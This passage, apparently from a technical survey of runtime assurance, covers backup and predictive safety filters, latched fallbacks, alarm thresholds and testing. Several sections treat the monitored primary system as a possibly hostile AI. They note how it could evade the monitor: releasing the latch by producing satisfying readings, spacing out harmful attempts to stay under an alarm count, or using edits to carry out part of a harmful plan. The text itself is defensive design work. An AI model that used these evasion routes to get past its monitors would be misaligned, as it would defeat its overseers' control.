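Inside the safe set, this optimisation always has a solution, because the fallback's action is one. If the monitor executes that action, the system moves along the path the monitor had already predicted. The margins along that path then have a zero rate of change, so the barrier condition holds. It also holds at the end of the path, assuming that the fallback keeps the system in the backup set and that *α* is large enough there. The argument covers any number of rules, as long as one fallback can obey them all.

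### Predictive safety filters

A backup barrier function relies on one fixed fallback for recovery. A predictive safety filter plans a new recovery at each decision, so it can find one that the fixed fallback would miss, such as steering around an obstacle instead of braking. In *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018), the monitor chooses a sequence of *N* actions. The first action must be as close as possible to the proposed one, every predicted state must obey the rules, and the last state must lie in a terminal set where a known controller can keep the system safe. The monitor executes only the first action and then plans again.

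If no full-length plan exists at the next step, the monitor looks for a plan one step shorter. Such a plan always exists if the model is correct, because the monitor can use the rest of the previous plan. If full-length planning keeps failing, the plans get shorter until the system reaches the terminal set, where the known controller takes over.

The simplest version of the filter also forbids plans that pass through states where the model is inaccurate. The full version accounts for uncertainty by tightening the rules along the plan, so that the real system stays safe with a chosen probability. Wabersich and Zeilinger demonstrated it on a simulated pendulum that had to swing up without overshooting, starting with little data except near the bottom of the swing.

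### What the combination still assumes

Neither method removes the need for a correct model. Suppose a gust from behind leaves the vehicle moving at 18.5 m/s after the edited second, instead of 18.1 m/s. The fallback now needs 42.8 m to stop, but the wall is 40.75 m away, so the vehicle would hit it at about 4 m/s. Emergency braking at 5 m/s² would still stop the vehicle 6.5 m short of the wall, but only because the designer kept that braking in reserve.

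Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn in *Predictive control barrier functions* that small deviations from the model can make a predictive filter fail. They add a second optimisation that always has a solution because it can violate the constraints at a penalty. It steers the system back to states where the original filter works.

The fallback's path must also stay safe as the surroundings change. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) points out that the monitor must compare each point on that path with where moving obstacles will be when the fallback reaches it, and must ensure a safe continuation after the prediction ends.

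Even with a perfect model, judging actions by whether a fallback could recover can make the monitor too cautious. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, compared three filters that shared the same fallback. One edits actions using a backup barrier function, and the other two switch to the fallback. Model predictive shielding switches unless the fallback could recover after one more step under the primary system, while gatekeeper switches unless the fallback could recover at any of several later moments.

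In one simulation, a robot had to reach a goal along a hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through at twice the robot's top speed. The robot's fallback was to hide in a side pocket. In the other simulation, a car drove along a clear lane, and its fallback was to cross an occupied lane to reach an empty one.

| Filter | Hallway: time primary system left alone | Hallway: goal reached | Highway: time primary system left alone |
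|---|---|---|---|
| Backup barrier function | 28.8% | No | 60.8% |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 67.5% |
| Gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 100% |

The editing filter intervened more often than either switching filter, but these figures don't measure the size of its changes, and each is an average of only five trials. Gatekeeper's advantage comes from looking further ahead, up to 10 seconds in the hallway, so it has to predict what the primary system will do during that time. Kim and colleagues used simple, known controllers, but an untrusted system might depart from the prediction when the fallback cannot yet recover. Model predictive shielding is more conservative but avoids this problem because it needs only the next action.

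### Four levels of control

A monitor also needs a plan for when its ordinary overrides are not enough. Dunlap and colleagues describe four levels in their docking paper:

| Level | What acts | When it acts | When it releases control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Primary system | In normal operation | Not applicable |
| Plan B | Filter that edits or switches | The monitor rejects a proposal | As soon as a proposal passes |
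| Plan C | Latched fallback | Plan B is insufficient, a fault undermines it, or an operator wants to pause and investigate | When a stated condition is met |
| Plan D | Last-resort mode, also latched | The system needs immediate action to prevent complete loss | When a stated condition is met |

For the docking spacecraft, Plan C is to fly to a parking orbit that needs no fuel. An example of Plan D is "sun safe mode", which points the solar panels at the Sun and the antenna at the Earth. In the vehicle example, Plan B could be the edit, Plan C braking at 4 m/s² until the vehicle stops, and Plan D emergency braking at 5 m/s².

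Dunlap and colleagues' two simulated-trajectory filters already use the Plan C controller to decide which actions are acceptable. This is sensible because Plan B then keeps the system in states from which Plan C can recover. However, they tested only Plan B filters, so their results don't show how well the handovers to Plan C or Plan D work.

A designer has to turn these descriptions into signals that the monitor can detect. Plan C could start when the optimisation fails, when the system's motion no longer matches the model, or when the monitor has rejected too many proposals. Plan D could start when the system is in a state from which Plan C cannot recover. Plan D cannot just be a stronger version of Plan C, because the safest action after a collision, for example, may be to stay still.

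One way to arrange the levels is to chain filters, as Ravaioli and colleagues' software library allows. Each filter checks the output of the one before it, and the highest-priority filter comes last. A latched fallback at the end of the chain can then override an earlier edit.

### Who may release a latch

Hobbs and colleagues list several possible release conditions. The fallback can run for a fixed time or until it brings the system to a particular configuration, or a human operator can return control after assessing the problem. Some designs require a computer reset supervised by a person.

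The right condition for releasing the latch depends on why it closed. Auto GCAS releases control once the aircraft will clear the terrain, which makes sense because the terrain was the problem. If the latch closed because the primary system kept proposing dangerous actions, a safe position is no reason to trust it again. Someone should examine the rejected proposals and find out what caused them before releasing the latch.

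An untrusted primary system should not be able to release the latch, either directly or by producing the readings that satisfy the release condition. Auto GCAS lets its primary system, the pilot, interrupt a recovery. That is reasonable because the pilot has authority over the aircraft and may have information the computer lacks, but giving the same power to an AI that might be hostile would defeat the purpose of the latch.

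### How many alarms should close the latch?

If a harmless run has 500 steps and the monitor wrongly rejects 0.1% of proposals, independently of one another, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. Waiting for more alarms before latching makes unnecessary latching much rarer, but gives a hostile system more attempts.

The last column below gives the chance that at least one harmful action gets through before the latch closes at alarm *k*. This chance is 1 − 0.9ᵏ if the primary system keeps proposing harmful actions and the monitor has an independent 90% chance of catching each one.

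| Latch closes at | Harmless runs interrupted | Overrides before control is withdrawn | Chance that a harmful action gets through first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First alarm | 39% | 0 | 10% |
| Second alarm | 9% | 1 | 19% |
| Third alarm | 1.4% | 2 | 27% |

Latching at the third alarm is attractive if Plan B reliably makes each rejected action safe and a harmful action that the monitor misses does limited damage. If a single missed action could be catastrophic, even the 10% in the first row is too high, and the designer needs a better monitor rather than a different latch.

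The threshold also depends on how long the system runs. Over 5,000 steps, about 88% of harmless runs would have three or more false alarms. The monitor could count only recent alarms, but a hostile system could then stay under the threshold by spacing out its attempts.

In practice, false alarms are often correlated. A faulty sensor, for example, might cause five in a row. If all false alarms come in bursts of five and the average rate is still 0.1%, a burst starts in 0.02% of steps, and about 9.5% of 500-step runs contain one. Latching at either the first or the third alarm then interrupts about 9.5% of runs, compared with 39% and 1.4% if false alarms were independent. Waiting for the third alarm has almost no benefit, because the first is nearly always followed by two more.

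False alarms can also cluster in particular tasks. If one run in ten has a 1% false-alarm rate and the others have no false alarms, the average is again 0.1%. Latching at the third alarm would then interrupt about 88% of those high-rate runs and none of the others.

The override itself can also cause correlated alarms, since repeated edits at the edge of the safe set, or chattering, can set off several alarms from one cause. Counting each cluster as one alarm would reduce unnecessary latching, but it would also let a hostile system make several attempts that count as only one alarm. It is safer to measure how alarms cluster in harmless runs before choosing the threshold.

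### Choosing a design

Hobbs and colleagues advise against using a monitor if a simple controller could do the job, or if engineers can exhaustively verify the primary system. A monitor adds cost, components that can fail and a larger target for attackers. If the system does need one, these questions settle much of the design:

1. Is there a meaningful distance between actions? For forces and speeds there usually is. Without one, as with text and tool calls, the monitor should block the action, hand over control, or substitute an action using explicit rules.

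2. Is the fallback safe from every state where the monitor may call it? If so, the monitor can also use it to test edits. If it is safe from only some states, the monitor must keep the system within them or have another fallback for the rest. For example, an airline agent's monitor should check that a new booking is possible before it allows the agent to cancel the old one.

3. How wrong can the model be? If engineers can put a firm bound on its errors, they should build a matching margin into the safe set. If they can't, the fallback should act earlier, and the monitor should keep comparing predictions with what happens. Bounds estimated from data need particular care. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, note that one common method, Bayesian linear regression, is overconfident if the designer chose the wrong form of equation. Ravaioli and colleagues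 recommend a high-fidelity model for simulating a fallback.

4. Might the primary system be hostile? If so, the monitor should latch after few alarms and should not rely on predictions of the primary system's later behaviour. Edits are also less attractive, because they can carry out the permitted part of a harmful plan. If the primary system is merely unreliable, edits that release control at once are usually less disruptive.

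The answers can conflict. A drone in gusty wind may suit small edits because its actions are easy to compare, but need a stronger fallback because the model of its motion is poor. Making small edits with a wide safety margin, backed by a landing that stays in control once triggered, would meet both needs, but it would require more computation and more components to verify.

### Testing the whole system

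Engineers should test the primary system with the monitor off, in simulation or another safe setting, because they can't otherwise see whether it has come to depend on overrides. In a useful variant of this test, the monitor runs but can't act. It records which proposals it would have rejected, and engineers can see what those proposals would have caused.

Next, they should inject model errors and keep increasing them until the system fails. In the vehicle example, this means weakening the brakes gradually, delaying the speed reading and adding unexpected pushes. The errors should exceed the bound that the designer assumed, since tests within it cannot show how the system fails. Hobbs and colleagues describe checks for missing "heartbeat" signals from components and for readings outside a reasonable range. Freezing a sensor at a plausible value is a good test of these checks, because the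 reading stays within that range.

Engineers should also force handovers at bad moments, even when the monitor would not have intervened. For example, they could force one when a car is halfway through a junction, a robot is close to its speed limit, or an agent is between two linked transactions. They should also test switching from one fallback to another, since those switches caused the violations on Jäger and colleagues' physical robot. They should test returning control separately, because the primary system may resume a plan that no longer fits the situation.

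Finally, engineers need enough harmless runs to measure false alarms. If false alarms are independent, about 3,000 steps without one would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of steps trigger one. If they are correlated, engineers should count interrupted runs instead. About 300 independent runs without an interruption would show with the same confidence that the latch interrupts fewer than 1% of runs. The test runs have to resemble the system's real work, including its difficult tasks.

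### The aviation standard

Hobbs and colleagues describe ASTM F3269, the standard for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft, as a way to certify aircraft when engineers cannot verify the advanced controllers to existing standards. It requires extensive verification of the fallback, the monitor and the logic that switches between controllers. Its architecture can include several fallbacks at the same level, with a switch that takes all of them into account.

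Simple switching logic and fallbacks planned in advance have an advantage because they leave less to verify. If a design combines edits with a fallback, engineers must also check the optimisation that chooses the edits and what happens when it fails.

Engineers can verify the components separately if each one's guarantees match the assumptions of the next. For example, if a vehicle's fallback is safe only below 20 m/s, the monitor has to guarantee that it will hand over control before the vehicle reaches that speed.
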